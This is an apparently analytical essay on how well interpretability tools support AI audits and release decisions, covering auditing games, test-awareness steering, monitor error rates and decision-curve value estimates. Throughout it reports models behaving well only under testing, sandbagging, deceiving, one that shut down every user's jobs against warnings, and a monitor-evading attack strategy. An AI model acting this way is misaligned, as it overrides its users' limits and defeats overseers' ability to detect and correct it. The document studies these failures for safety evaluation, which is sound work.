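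When the natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer, it usually changed it to "no effect". With the tool, Opus's hit rate for changes that mattered fell from 73% to 63%, and its false alarm rate fell from 26% to 19%. Overall accuracy barely changed, but an auditor who worried mainly about missing a real cause would have been worse off. The tool might have helped an auditor more worried about false leads, but requiring a higher probability before predicting an effect would have given much the same result without it.

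### How the flaw got there

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that these tools helped in the auditing games but not here because a planted flaw shows up in activations as something out of place. If a model has a secret word, for instance, an auditor can look for concepts that are active but appear nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out in the activations.

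If planted flaws stand out because of how researchers plant them, the planting method should affect how easily tools find them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested this with 61 small models that had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. The study used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool revealed a quirk were therefore not just due to the quirk's strength.

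The tools' results varied widely between training methods, and the method that produced the models easiest to audit often changed with the quirk or tool. Results also depended on the source of the training data, even with the same quirk and method. Shuffling the order of the data had little effect, so the variation is probably not random noise.

The researchers also trained 96 models on the outputs of others that had a quirk, a process called distillation. With activation oracles, an AI investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% in the distilled ones. One possible reason is that the original training texts were stylistically unnatural and left a trace, which a distilled model doesn't inherit because it learns only from another model's ordinary replies. The lowest scores also included models in which the researchers had added the quirk during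 a normal stage of training. This method is probably closer to how an accidental flaw would arise, so games with more conventional model organisms may well make the tools look better than they are.

Damage to the model organism can have the opposite effect. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined models from Pando and from Szablewski and colleagues' collection. Training had made some of them worse at ordinary conversation and their written reasoning easy to tell apart from the original model's. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. These are only correlations, but they suggest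 that a tool can fail in a game because the target is broken in ways that a released model wouldn't be.

We can't tell which bias is larger for a given tool, so a single uplift figure from one set of model organisms is a poor guide to a real audit. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in many different ways, and reporting how strongly each model shows its quirk. They also found that the best results usually required comparing the target with a version of the model that lacked the quirk, which auditors of a new frontier model often don't have. The models in their study had only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so we don't know how large these effects are in large models with dangerous flaws.

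### Tools as a source of ideas

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that natural-language autoencoders may suggest something worth checking even if they are often wrong. They say that auditors of frontier models usually start with only vague ideas about why a model did something, and can't turn these into precise questions. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the autoencoder's text showed that the model took the user for a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers find it hard to imagine a question that would have led them to this. They also trust unprompted text more than an answer to a leading question, which may be only a plausible guess.

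Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the ideas were hard to come up with. They took four of the case studies published by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models whose training data ended before the case studies appeared. For each behaviour, they asked each model ten times for its five best hypotheses. The table gives the number of attempts, out of ten, in which the model listed the published cause first or among its first three hypotheses.

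| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first | Opus 4.1, top three | Opus 4.5, first | Opus 4.5, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in the wrong language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignoring a calculator's wrong result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer despite correct reasoning | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model would rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to propose roughly the right cause of a surprising behaviour. If so, auditors mostly need help choosing between hypotheses, which is what CHIVE tests. Ong, Kantamneni and Marks worked on both papers, so the disagreement is not between separate groups of researchers.

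The table seriously challenges the claim that the tool supplied ideas nobody else would have had. But the test is small, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have influenced what they mentioned. Auditors also still have to test the guesses. An investigation with CHIVE costs $1 to $2 in fees for the AI investigator, so auditors can afford to test many hypotheses about prompts. Searching for faulty training data could take much longer, so an auditor with three candidate causes would benefit from knowing which to try first. The autoencoder may have helped in this way with the wrong-language answers, for which Opus 4.5 put the real cause first in only three of ten attempts.

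An auditor also has to notice a behaviour before asking what causes it. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can help scan many transcripts for unusual outputs and suggest what a planted quirk might be. AuditBench sets the second of these tasks, and its agents often failed to think of the right behaviour even with ten guesses. So the two sides are partly discussing different tasks. The evidence against the tools is strongest when someone has already described the behaviour and can test possible causes by changing the prompt.

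### Questions that nothing else can answer

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs an interpretability tool to answer the questions in CHIVE. They argue that tools are most needed for questions whose answers no other method can check, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested affected its behaviour.

The argument for testing on answerable questions, as CHIVE does, is that only these can show whether a tool is right. A tool that did well on them would deserve more trust on other questions, and failure is a bad sign. A defender of the tools could object that a suspicion of being tested is a state of the model, which a tool might detect even if it couldn't trace the cause of a coding error. This is a fair objection to using CHIVE to judge whether tools can detect such states. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the suspicion changed the model's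 behaviour, because that is a question about a causal link, and the tools' outputs hardly ever included one.

Some of the other experiments support the idea that tools help most where alternatives fail. Gradient methods helped in Pando only when the models' explanations were missing or false, and the natural-language autoencoder brought no benefit once the agent could easily find the invented documents. But a lack of alternatives does not guarantee that a tool is valuable. It also leaves auditors with no way to notice when the tool is wrong, so they need to know its error rates in advance.

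### The missing false alarm rates

Auditing games mostly measure one of the two error rates. Every target in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and so does the model in the reward-model game. A success rate on such targets is similar to a hit rate, H, but does not measure F, the share of harmless models in which the auditor would report a flaw.

AuditBench's scoring widens the gap. A run counts as a success even if the agent makes one correct prediction and nine false ones. If the same agent had to make ten predictions about a harmless model, it would name ten flaws and have a false alarm rate of 100%. A release team can't act on a list like that without a way to tell which flaws are real.

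The missing false-alarm rate, F, could reverse a comparison between tools. For a developer whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, relative economic value is H − F, where H is the hit rate. If, purely for illustration, we treat the AuditBench success rates as hit rates, adding raw text completion and its helper would raise H from 0.355 to 0.580. If this also raised F by more than 0.225, the developer would be better off without these tools. A tool can generate false accusations, as honesty steering did when it led models to confess to faults they didn't have.

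Some studies include partial controls. Szablewski and colleagues checked how often their judge would find a quirk, such as the submarine quirk, in outputs from a model with a different quirk. For activation oracles, this almost never happened. The check rules out one kind of lucky match, but not false claims about a model with no quirk. CHIVE reports both error rates because it included changes that had no effect, but those rates apply to claims about prompts, not to whole models.

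In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models for another team to audit. Two hid their abilities in tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. The auditors estimated the probability that each model was hiding its abilities. To win, they had to give at least 90% to both models that were and at most 50% to all three harmless ones. In the first phase, they caught one of the two models hiding their abilities and mistakenly flagged all three harmless ones. In a second phase, with more methods available, they classified two of the five correctly.

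Taylor and colleagues warn that they had too few models to estimate detection rates. Three false alarms on three harmless models are compatible with a true false alarm rate as low as 29%, at 95% confidence, and those models were deliberately deceptive. In an easier test by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that made no effort to hide their sabotage, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The false alarm rate in that test could still be as high as 84%. To bring this upper limit below 5%, auditors would have to examine 72 harmless models without a false alarm. AuditBench already has 56 flawed models, so a set of harmless ones on that scale should be feasible.

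## What interpretability evidence has done in release decisions

Developers have cited interpretability outputs in their safety assessments without waiting for these error rates. Their published documents show which outputs they looked at and which ones reassured them, but an output can take up several pages without having affected the release.

### Decisive evidence

A finding is decisive if a different result would have led to a different action. Findings from the hypothetical Tool A are decisive for a developer with α = 0.05, who holds back the models it flags and releases the rest. A developer with α = 0.40 releases every model whatever Tool A reports, so the findings affect only this developer's confidence in a choice already made.

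A reassuring test result is also decisive if the developer would have held the model back after a bad one, even though the launch went ahead as planned. An outsider therefore can't tell from the release alone whether the result was decisive, and needs to know what the developer would have done with a different one.

When judging whether a tool could change a release decision, it makes sense to consider only results that had a realistic chance of occurring, because nearly every tool could in principle produce some result that would stop a release, such as text about sabotaging the developer in every transcript. Findings can also make each other redundant. If a model lies openly in tests while its deception features are active, either finding might be enough to stop its release, so removing one might not change the decision.

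### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released in April with the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, assesses the risk that the model might act on its own in ways that make later disasters more likely, for instance by undermining safety research inside the company. It rates this risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

Anthropic instead restricted the model largely because of its hacking skills. In one test from the system card, the model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview did so reliably and could exploit four different bugs, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit only one, and not reliably. In another test, Mythos Preview became the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours.

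The evidence about alignment favoured release. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, and the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to restrict the release. Slightly better or worse interpretability findings would presumably not have changed the decision, because the model's hacking skills would have been the same. Much worse findings might have led Anthropic to withhold the model from its partners as well.

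We don't know what those findings would have been. In the risk update's section on observations that could change the assessment, Anthropic accepts that many findings could make parts of the assessment inapplicable to a future model. It expects to repeat the analysis for training runs that might change the overall picture, but it names no specific finding, internal or behavioural, that would do so.

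### Internal evidence in the risk assessment

White-box work, meaning any study of a model's activations or weights, appears in the assessment partly as background. Anthropic considered whether an earlier model might have hidden bad goals by never acting on them. Its main argument against this was that models up to Opus 4.6 were so poor at concealment that they would have given themselves away. Anthropic was "further reassured by the limited amount of white-box interpretability-based investigation" on recent models.

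This reassurance concerns the predecessors of Mythos Preview, so it applies to Mythos Preview only if the models are similar. Anthropic relies on that similarity less than it did in the past, because the jump in capabilities was larger than between previous releases. Less favourable white-box results might have weakened the background argument, but they seem unlikely to have changed the overall rating on their own.

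Anthropic describes a more direct use of internal evidence in an experiment on whether Mythos Preview behaved well only because it recognised tests. Researchers used matched prompts to find a vector for awareness of tests, much as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their steering experiment, and built two more vectors the same way, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when observed. The researchers then suppressed each vector during automated audits, about as strongly as they could without garbling the model's output. As a control, they also suppressed vectors unrelated to tests, such as one for the difference between a train arriving and leaving.

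With the test-related vectors suppressed, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in its willingness to help with harmful requests. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without suppression.

Anthropic found this reassuring because the risk update does not cover deliberate misuse by people. If the model had started sabotaging research once the vectors were suppressed, the company could hardly have concluded that awareness of tests posed little risk to its assessment. So the result may have been decisive for the risk rating, though probably not for the restriction.

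The weight given to the good result should depend on how often the method would expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Anthropic, which calls the method realism steering, acknowledges that it does "not have direct evidence that realism steering would reliably detect such misalignment". It cites earlier work by Hua and colleagues as some support for the method in general, but nobody has shown that this support carries over to Anthropic's settings. The company also ran the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview and didn't use steering in its most realistic audits.

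An invented example shows how much this gap can matter to a release decision. Suppose that 5% of models behave well only in tests they recognise, and that steering never raises a false alarm. If steering exposes 90% of these models, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has this problem from 5% to about 0.5%. If it exposes only 30%, the chance falls to about 3.6%. A developer who releases only when the chance is below 1% should therefore release in the first case but not in the second, even though the test result is the same.

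Anthropic's primary evidence was the model's monitored work inside the company, rather than steering. Because this work was real, a model behaving well for a test could not distort the evidence. The company also lists 21 factors that reduce the risk along six possible routes to harm. Only one, which Anthropic rates as weak, explicitly mentions interpretability, and it refers to methods that Anthropic expects to improve. Several other factors draw on the alignment assessment as a whole, so the steering experiment contributes to them indirectly.

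The evidence for Anthropic's monitors, which read what the model writes, is much easier to use than the evidence for realism steering. The company reports that one monitor flagged 97% of a set of attempts to carry out a hidden side task and 1% of ordinary internal traffic. If nearly all that traffic is harmless, these figures are roughly a hit rate and a false alarm rate. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also found an attack strategy that the monitor almost never caught. From these results, a reader can begin to work out how useful this monitor is and where it fails, which isn't possible for realism steering.

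### The review before internal use

Interpretability evidence had a better chance of being decisive in the 24-hour review before Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview widely. According to Anthropic, a team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including an audit with the model's awareness of tests suppressed. Most of the others examined behaviour. For example, the team replayed a week of real coding requests, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. Research leaders reviewed a single recommendation based on all the results.

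The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and wide internal use began on 24 February. If sabotage had risen sharply during the steered audit, the company might well not have gone ahead, but it doesn't say what result would have been bad enough to stop it.

The review missed the worst behaviour, which appeared only in later use. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic explains that its audits couldn't imitate very long working sessions, that rare behaviour appears only in large numbers of transcripts, and that a 24-hour limit encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. Suppressing the model's awareness of tests wouldn't have solved any of these problems. A steered audit uses the same kind of staged conversation as an ordinary one, so both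 will probably miss a flaw that never arises in those conversations.

White-box tools helped Anthropic understand some of the incidents, which staff already knew about. The tools showed features for concealment and strategic manipulation at moments when the model's own words were ambiguous.

### Decisions during training

The clearest case of interpretability evidence changing an action comes from training. The system that flagged transcripts with unusually active features revealed problems in the training of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reports sometimes correcting them.

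In one flagged episode, the model had to delete files as part of a change, but a bug had left it without a tool for doing so, and it emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active as the model considered this plan. The result was a valid solution, so checking only the finished work would have revealed nothing wrong. Anthropic was concerned that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represented as moral ones.

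A tool with many false alarms can still be valuable for decisions like this if it misses few problems. The cost-loss ratio is low because a false alarm takes up little more than the time someone needs to read a transcript, while training on a faulty task could affect the finished model. The same tool might be worthless for deciding on a release, where a false alarm could delay a model for months. However, Anthropic doesn't list the problems it corrected or say whether people reading the transcripts would have found them without the tool.

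Simpler methods sometimes worked better than examining the model's internals. When the company tried to explain why training had increased some kinds of misbehaviour, it struggled to trace the change to particular internal representations. In some cases, it found the training examples responsible by searching the data for key phrases or commands.

### Anthropic's audit exercises

A developer can also test its whole audit process on model organisms. Anthropic counts four such exercises but describes five in the risk update.

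| Target | Auditor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive | People | Found the problem and its cause |
| Ten versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 with instructions to behave oddly | Automated audit | Identified 7 of 10 |
| Four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | Automated audit and a brief manual review | Rated all four worse than their comparison models |
| Three malign versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two benign ones | A person with an auditing agent | Identified all three and flagged neither benign one |
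| A model that introduces flaws into code | Alignment audit | Missed it |

These results are hard to combine into a hit rate because the targets differed so much in difficulty. Haiku 3.5 was the only target that Anthropic had extensively optimised to make its flaw hard to discover. The Sonnet 4.5 exercise is the easier test by Treutlein and colleagues described earlier.

The Sonnet 4 exercise also shows why ranking models is easier than deciding whether to release one. Reviewers found highly concerning deception in all four misaligned versions, enough to prompt a major investigation if found in a real model. They found concerning behaviour in all four comparison models too, though less of it. Anthropic attributes this to how it had trained them. An auditor who saw only one of the eight models might have struggled to tell whether it was bad enough to hold back.

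The miss came in the most recent exercise. Anthropic points out that the harmful behaviour didn't arise in its current internal use, that its monitors caught the behaviour when it did occur, and that its training monitors flagged the data used to create the model. It regards the miss as consistent with its general warning that an audit can overlook behaviour that rarely or never occurs in testing. These points reasonably defend the company's safeguards as a whole, but they also mean that a clean audit is weak evidence that such behaviour is absent. Despite the miss, the company rated the overall risk as very low. If it would have given the same rating after a successful audit, the exercise didn't determine the rating.

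None of the five results isolates what interpretability tools contributed. Public auditing benchmarks compare audits with and without these tools, but they use other models and other auditors.

### Later releases

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for everyone and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Two days later it corrected the system card, mainly to describe a revised safeguard. None of the corrections it listed concerned the white-box findings about alignment.

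Anthropic again used evidence about capabilities to decide who could use what. Mythos 5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on most hacking tests. Anthropic also asked six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists, which suggested that the model could make up for missing expertise. Anthropic put extra restrictions on hacking and biology in Fable 5.

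A tool that reads activations did help make the general release possible, but as a safeguard. Anthropic describes a probe that screens all of Fable 5's traffic for harmful hacking. It passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, which takes the probe's result into account when deciding whether to block them. In one hacking benchmark, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Without effective safeguards, Anthropic would presumably have restricted the whole model, as it had Mythos Preview.

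The decision to trust the safeguards was based on tests of whether the probe and the second model together caught enough attacks. Those tests didn't require anyone to know what the activations meant. The figures cover the combined system, so they don't show how much the probe contributed.

White-box evidence played a smaller part in the alignment assessment of Mythos 5. The overall risk rating stayed the same, although the model showed more signs of test awareness than most earlier models. Anthropic measured this awareness with probes, with natural-language autoencoders and by asking the model afterwards how likely it was that a conversation had been a test. All three measures were higher for more suspicious scenarios, but they correlated only weakly with each other. For audits based on real coding sessions, the probe readings were similar to those from real use, while the autoencoder readings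 were much higher. A developer that planned to delay a release if awareness was too high could reach opposite decisions depending on which measure it had chosen.

The steering results were also harder to interpret than those for Mythos Preview. Anthropic suppressed the vectors at a tenth of the nominal strength it had used before. Only one vector, for behaving differently when observed, clearly reduced mentions of tests and increased misbehaviour when suppressed. Some irrelevant control vectors changed misbehaviour by a similar amount, so part of the increase may have come simply from disturbing the model. The company concluded that awareness of tests was probably not hiding egregious misbehaviour in the kinds of situation it had tested. The steering results support this only weakly, because such a weak intervention might not have removed the awareness. As with Mythos Preview, the company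 also relied on the model's record in real internal use.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November despite the 43% reading, which was higher than its predecessor's. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had described a rate of about 29%, on a different measure, as "low enough" that it could have a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour. It did not say what rate would have been too high.

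OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests is the clearest public case in which evidence about alignment was decisive. OpenAI cited two kinds of behaviour, deception and going beyond what users had asked for. It may also have examined the model's internals, but it could have identified both problems without doing so.

When a model misbehaves this visibly, internal evidence adds little to the decision, though it may help with retraining. It could add much more when a model has a hidden flaw but behaves well in every test. The developer would then have to trust the internal evidence over all the behavioural evidence, which would be hard to justify when nobody knows the tool's error rates. None of these cases shows a developer overruling the behavioural evidence in this way.

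### What public documents leave out

A system card explains a decision the developer has already made. It seldom records who disagreed, which findings the decision-makers discussed, or what they would have decided if the results had been different. Anthropic also removed some text from the public version of the risk update to prevent misuse and protect commercial information. Its technical staff and some external reviewers can see the full version.

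These gaps could hide decisive internal evidence. If a troubling finding about a model's internals led a team to retrain it months before release, the final card might describe only the improved model. The gaps could also make internal evidence look more important than it was. The Mythos Preview card has 32 pages on the model's internals, but readers can't tell from that length whether anyone deciding on the release used them.

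For Mythos 5, Anthropic tried a partial remedy by giving a copy of Mythos Preview access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, including most of the discussion of the alignment assessment. It then asked the model whether a draft of the assessment misrepresented anything important or left out major concerns. Such a review could expose a gap between what staff believed and what the company published. But Anthropic didn't ask which findings had influenced the release, and the model was the company's own and had been instructed not to disclose competitively sensitive information.

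A developer could tell outsiders more by recording, before each test, which results would lead it to delay, restrict or retrain the model, and publishing that record with the outcome. For instance, it might commit to a delay if steering produced a single transcript with a deception score above 7. A strict rule like this could do harm if the tool gave a wrong result, because the developer would have to act on it. The developer could avoid that problem by publishing the threshold and explaining any departure from it, which would still show whether the test could have changed the decision.

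## Estimating a value curve for a release decision

A developer that publishes its thresholds in advance shows that a test could change a release decision. A value curve would show how much better off people are because of the test, which the thresholds alone do not. Nobody appears to have published a value curve for any AI safety evaluation, although a few works supply parts of one.

The small audit by Guo and colleagues measured how much a sparse autoencoder improved accuracy, a measure that covers only one cost-loss ratio. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how likely tests are to reveal that an AI system has passed a danger threshold, but not the benefit of knowing this.

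Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, come closest to weighing costs against benefits, though for reliability and not safety. They studied a company that used an AI agent to interview job applicants and paid people $7,806 a month to rate recordings of the interviews. In September 2026, the company received about 428 fewer support tickets about interviews than if these had kept pace with tickets about technical issues since May. If each ticket costs $100 to handle, the ratings pay for themselves if they caused at least 18% of the reduction. We can't tell from the data whether they did, because the company rated the agent throughout and had nothing to compare it with.

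Estimating a value curve for an interpretability tool requires such a comparison. The steps are:

1. Name the possible actions and the harmful condition.
2. Settle what the decision-maker will know without the tool.
3. Have auditors examine flawed and harmless models, both with the tool and without it.
4. Estimate H and F for each set of audits.
5. Calculate V for both sets over a range of cost-loss ratios and base rates.
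6. Convert the difference into a cost and subtract what the tool costs to use.

### Defining the decision

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluators state in their reports which outcomes would trigger which actions, such as shipping a model, redesigning it or monitoring it more closely. *From More to Better* (2026) also recommends that every evaluation have a clear role in decisions, but not necessarily in the launch decision. For example, a test of one debugging skill might just help developers fix a coding agent. Whether a weakness found by the test should block a launch depends on how often users would encounter it and how serious the consequences would be.

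Zhang and Esposito prove that an evaluation has no value if the company can't act on the results or has fixed its schedule of repairs in advance. An evaluation likewise has no value to a developer that will launch on a set date whatever its auditors find.

The harmful condition has to be specific enough for researchers to plant it in a model. "The model is misaligned" is too vague, but "the model sabotages safety research when it thinks nobody will check" could work.

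The second step sets the baseline that the tool has to improve on. In the reward-model game, the natural-language autoencoder did not help once the agent could search the pretraining data. A developer that can search its own data should therefore let the auditors search it in both sets of audits, while an outside evaluator without that access should run both sets without it.

### Running the audits

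Both sets of audits should cover the same models and allow the same total time. If the tool takes a day to use, auditors without it should get an extra day to question the model. Human auditors can't audit the same model twice, so researchers would have to randomly assign each auditor to one condition.

The harmless models need extra training similar to what the flawed ones received. Otherwise, an auditor might learn to recognise the extra training instead of the flaw. Auditors should also give a single verdict or probability for each model instead of a list of guesses.

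The same judge should grade all the audits. In Zhang and Esposito's study, two of the reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations when they rated the same batches of interviews, which is more than the agent's whole improvement of 0.53 over five months. When the stricter reviewer joined, the improvement seemed to stall. Switching to a stricter judge for one set of audits could similarly make a useful tool appear to have no benefit.

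The sample size is the number of models, not the number of audits. AuditBench's 896 audits per tool cover only 56 models, and 16 audits of one model provide little evidence of how the tool would do on other flaws.

The hit rate also depends on how severe the flaws are. Bova and colleagues place danger on a single scale. If a system at level y has passed the threshold y*, the chance that the tests reveal it is

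1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. With a constant sensitivity of 1, the tests would catch 63% of systems that are one unit past the threshold, but only about 10% of those that are a tenth of a unit past it. Researchers who plant only blatant flaws will therefore overestimate H. The model can't help with F, because it assumes that a test never finds a danger that isn't there.

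### From error rates to a curve

Suppose auditors examine 50 flawed and 100 harmless models. Without the tool, they flag 20 of the flawed models and 5 of the harmless ones (H = 0.40, F = 0.05). With it, they flag 30 and 10 (H = 0.60, F = 0.10). The table shows how much the tool adds to V if the developer uses the auditors' verdicts sensibly both with and without it.

| α | o = 0.01 | o = 0.05 | o = 0.20 |
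|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.06 | +0.15 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | +0.09 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.04 | +0.15 |

The tool helps mainly when α is close to the base rate. It does harm in two cells, because the extra false alarms add more loss than the extra hits remove. A developer who also had verdicts from auditors without the tool could avoid this harm by using those instead, but a real audit would probably produce only one verdict.

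V is a share of what perfect information would save, so the last step is to turn it back into a cost. If K is the cost of using the tool on one model, the net gain per model is

(V with the tool − V without it) × [min(α, o) − oα] × L − K

When α and o are both 0.05, the gain before subtracting K is about 14% of the loss from holding back a model. If a hold means a delay of 100 days, the tool is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 14 days to each audit. If α is 0.10 instead, the limit is about 4 days.

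### How little small samples settle

The exercise in which auditors identified all three malign models and flagged neither benign one is much too small for such a calculation. With exact 95% intervals, H could be as low as 0.29 and F as high as 0.84. The height of the value curve's peak, H − F, could therefore be anywhere from −0.55 to 1. The lower limit is pessimistic because it combines the two extremes, but someone who picked three of the five models at random would still get a perfect result one time in ten.

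F could still be fairly high even if a long run of harmless models produces no false alarms. The table gives the upper limit on F at 95% confidence.

| Harmless models, none flagged | F could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

The earlier figure of 72 models for a 5% limit came from a two-sided interval. A developer who wants only an upper limit on F needs 59 models.

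The difference between an F of 5% and an F of 1% matters when flaws are rare. Suppose 5% of models are flawed and a tool catches half of them. About a third of its flags are correct if F is 5%, compared with nearly three quarters if F is 1%.

Comparing two sets of audits takes even more models. In the invented experiment with 150 models, the tool raised H − F by 0.15, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.36 if the errors in the two sets are independent. The researchers would need nearly twice as many models to rule out zero if the difference stayed at 0.15. Using the same models in both sets should help, because some of the chance variation then cancels out.

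### What a clean audit is worth

Most audits of real models will probably find no hidden flaw, so it matters how much a clean result lowers the probability of one. In the game with a hidden motive and no access to training data, the agent won less than 3% of the time without the natural-language autoencoder and up to 15% of the time with it. Suppose 10% of models were flawed and audits detected flaws at rates of 3% and 15%, with no false alarms. A clean audit would then lower the probability of a flaw from 10% to 9.7% without the autoencoder and to 8.6% with it.

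The autoencoder makes a hit about five times as likely, but a clean result is still almost worthless. A developer with α = 0.05 would hold the model back both before and after the audit. For a developer with α = 0.20, V rises from 0.03 to 0.15, entirely because of the flaws the auditors find. The audit would need a hit rate of about 91% to bring the probability of a flaw down to 1%.

Repeating the audit may not solve the problem, because the audits' misses are unlikely to be independent. An autoencoder that reads the wrong layer, for example, could miss the same flaw every time. If the audits were independent and each had a 15% chance of finding the flaw, 15 of them would together have a 91% chance, but correlated misses would lower that figure. Repetition would also add false alarms. If each audit had a 1% chance of one, 15 independent audits would falsely flag about 14% of harmless models.

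### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers have a closely related method for judging tests and risk models. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, start from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. This threshold, t, shows how the patient weighs a needless treatment against a missed disease. A patient with a threshold of 10% would accept nine needless treatments for each one that was needed. The net benefit of a test is

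net benefit = oH − (1 − o)F × t/(1 − t)

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the same formula in medical terms, with sensitivity for H and specificity for 1 − F. A decision curve plots net benefit against t, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating nobody.

In a release decision, t equals α. At a threshold of 0.10 and a base rate of 5%, the invented Tool A has a net benefit of 0.029, equivalent to catching 29 flawed models in every 1,000 with no false alarms. Tool B's net benefit is 0.024. When t is at least o, as it is here, dividing net benefit by the base rate gives V. When t is below o, the comparison is with holding back every model, so the net benefit of doing so must be subtracted first. A release team may find "29 flawed models caught per 1,000" easier to understand than a share of perfect savings.

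Researchers who plant flaws also decide how many of their test models are flawed. Similarly, researchers in medical case-control studies choose how many sick and healthy people to include. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) adapts the method to such studies. The o in the formula has to be the share of flawed models among those that developers might release, and researchers can't estimate that share from the experiment.

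Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, point out a limitation of net benefit: users set their threshold as if the scores were calibrated. Vickers et al. (2023) describe two models for predicting prostate cancer, and the one with the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated. Millard and colleagues suggest adding a second curve that shows the best net benefit achievable by recalibrating the scores. For an interpretability tool, the gap between the curves would show how much net benefit a team loses by using the tool's probabilities without recalibrating them.

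They also warn against comparing or averaging net benefit across thresholds without further assumptions. The formula always counts a true case as 1, while the weight on a false alarm changes with t. The average can also include thresholds that nobody uses. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* discusses a related objection by Assel and colleagues that the Brier score is unsuitable for clinics, where only a narrow range of thresholds matters. The paper proposes averaging only over the relevant range, such as 5% to 20%.

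Vickers et al. explain that, under traditional decision theory, researchers should recommend the option with the highest expected utility, even if its advantage is not statistically significant. Uncertainty matters for deciding whether to do more research. By this reasoning, a developer with α = o = 0.05 who had to decide today should use the tool from the invented experiment if it is cheap enough, even though the interval includes zero. A developer with more time might do better to audit more models first. This reasoning depends on the estimate being unbiased, which is doubtful when it comes from planted flaws.

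### Unknown base rates

Nobody knows how many AI models have hidden flaws. Even if a developer had released 20 models and could be certain that none was flawed, the base rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. But V depends on the base rate and the cost-loss ratio only through one number:

r = (1 − o)C / [o(L − C)]

The ratio r is the cost of needless holds if the developer held every model, divided by the avoidable loss if the developer released every model. V equals H − Fr when r is at least 1, and (1 − F) − (1 − H)/r when r is below 1. Millard and colleagues describe a type of cost curve, introduced by Drummond and Holte, that also puts the base rate and the costs on one axis.

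People can therefore disagree about the base rate and the losses but agree on whether to use the tool. One developer might think that 1% of models are flawed and that a flawed release is as bad as 50 holds, while another might put these figures at 5% and 10 holds. Both get an r of about 2. In the invented experiment, the tool adds value when r is between 0.44 and 4 and does harm when it is between 4 and 8, so both developers should want it. They would still disagree about how much money it saves, because that depends on more than r.

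### Disputed or unbounded losses

Anthropic's risk update for Mythos Preview doesn't assign a numerical value to harm. One example of the kind of outcome it prioritises is a 50% or greater proportional increase in the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe. Vickers and Elkin's approach doesn't need a value for harm, since a developer can instead state the probability of a flaw at which it would hold a model back. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* accepts that this threshold is subjective and recommends plotting results over a reasonable range of thresholds.

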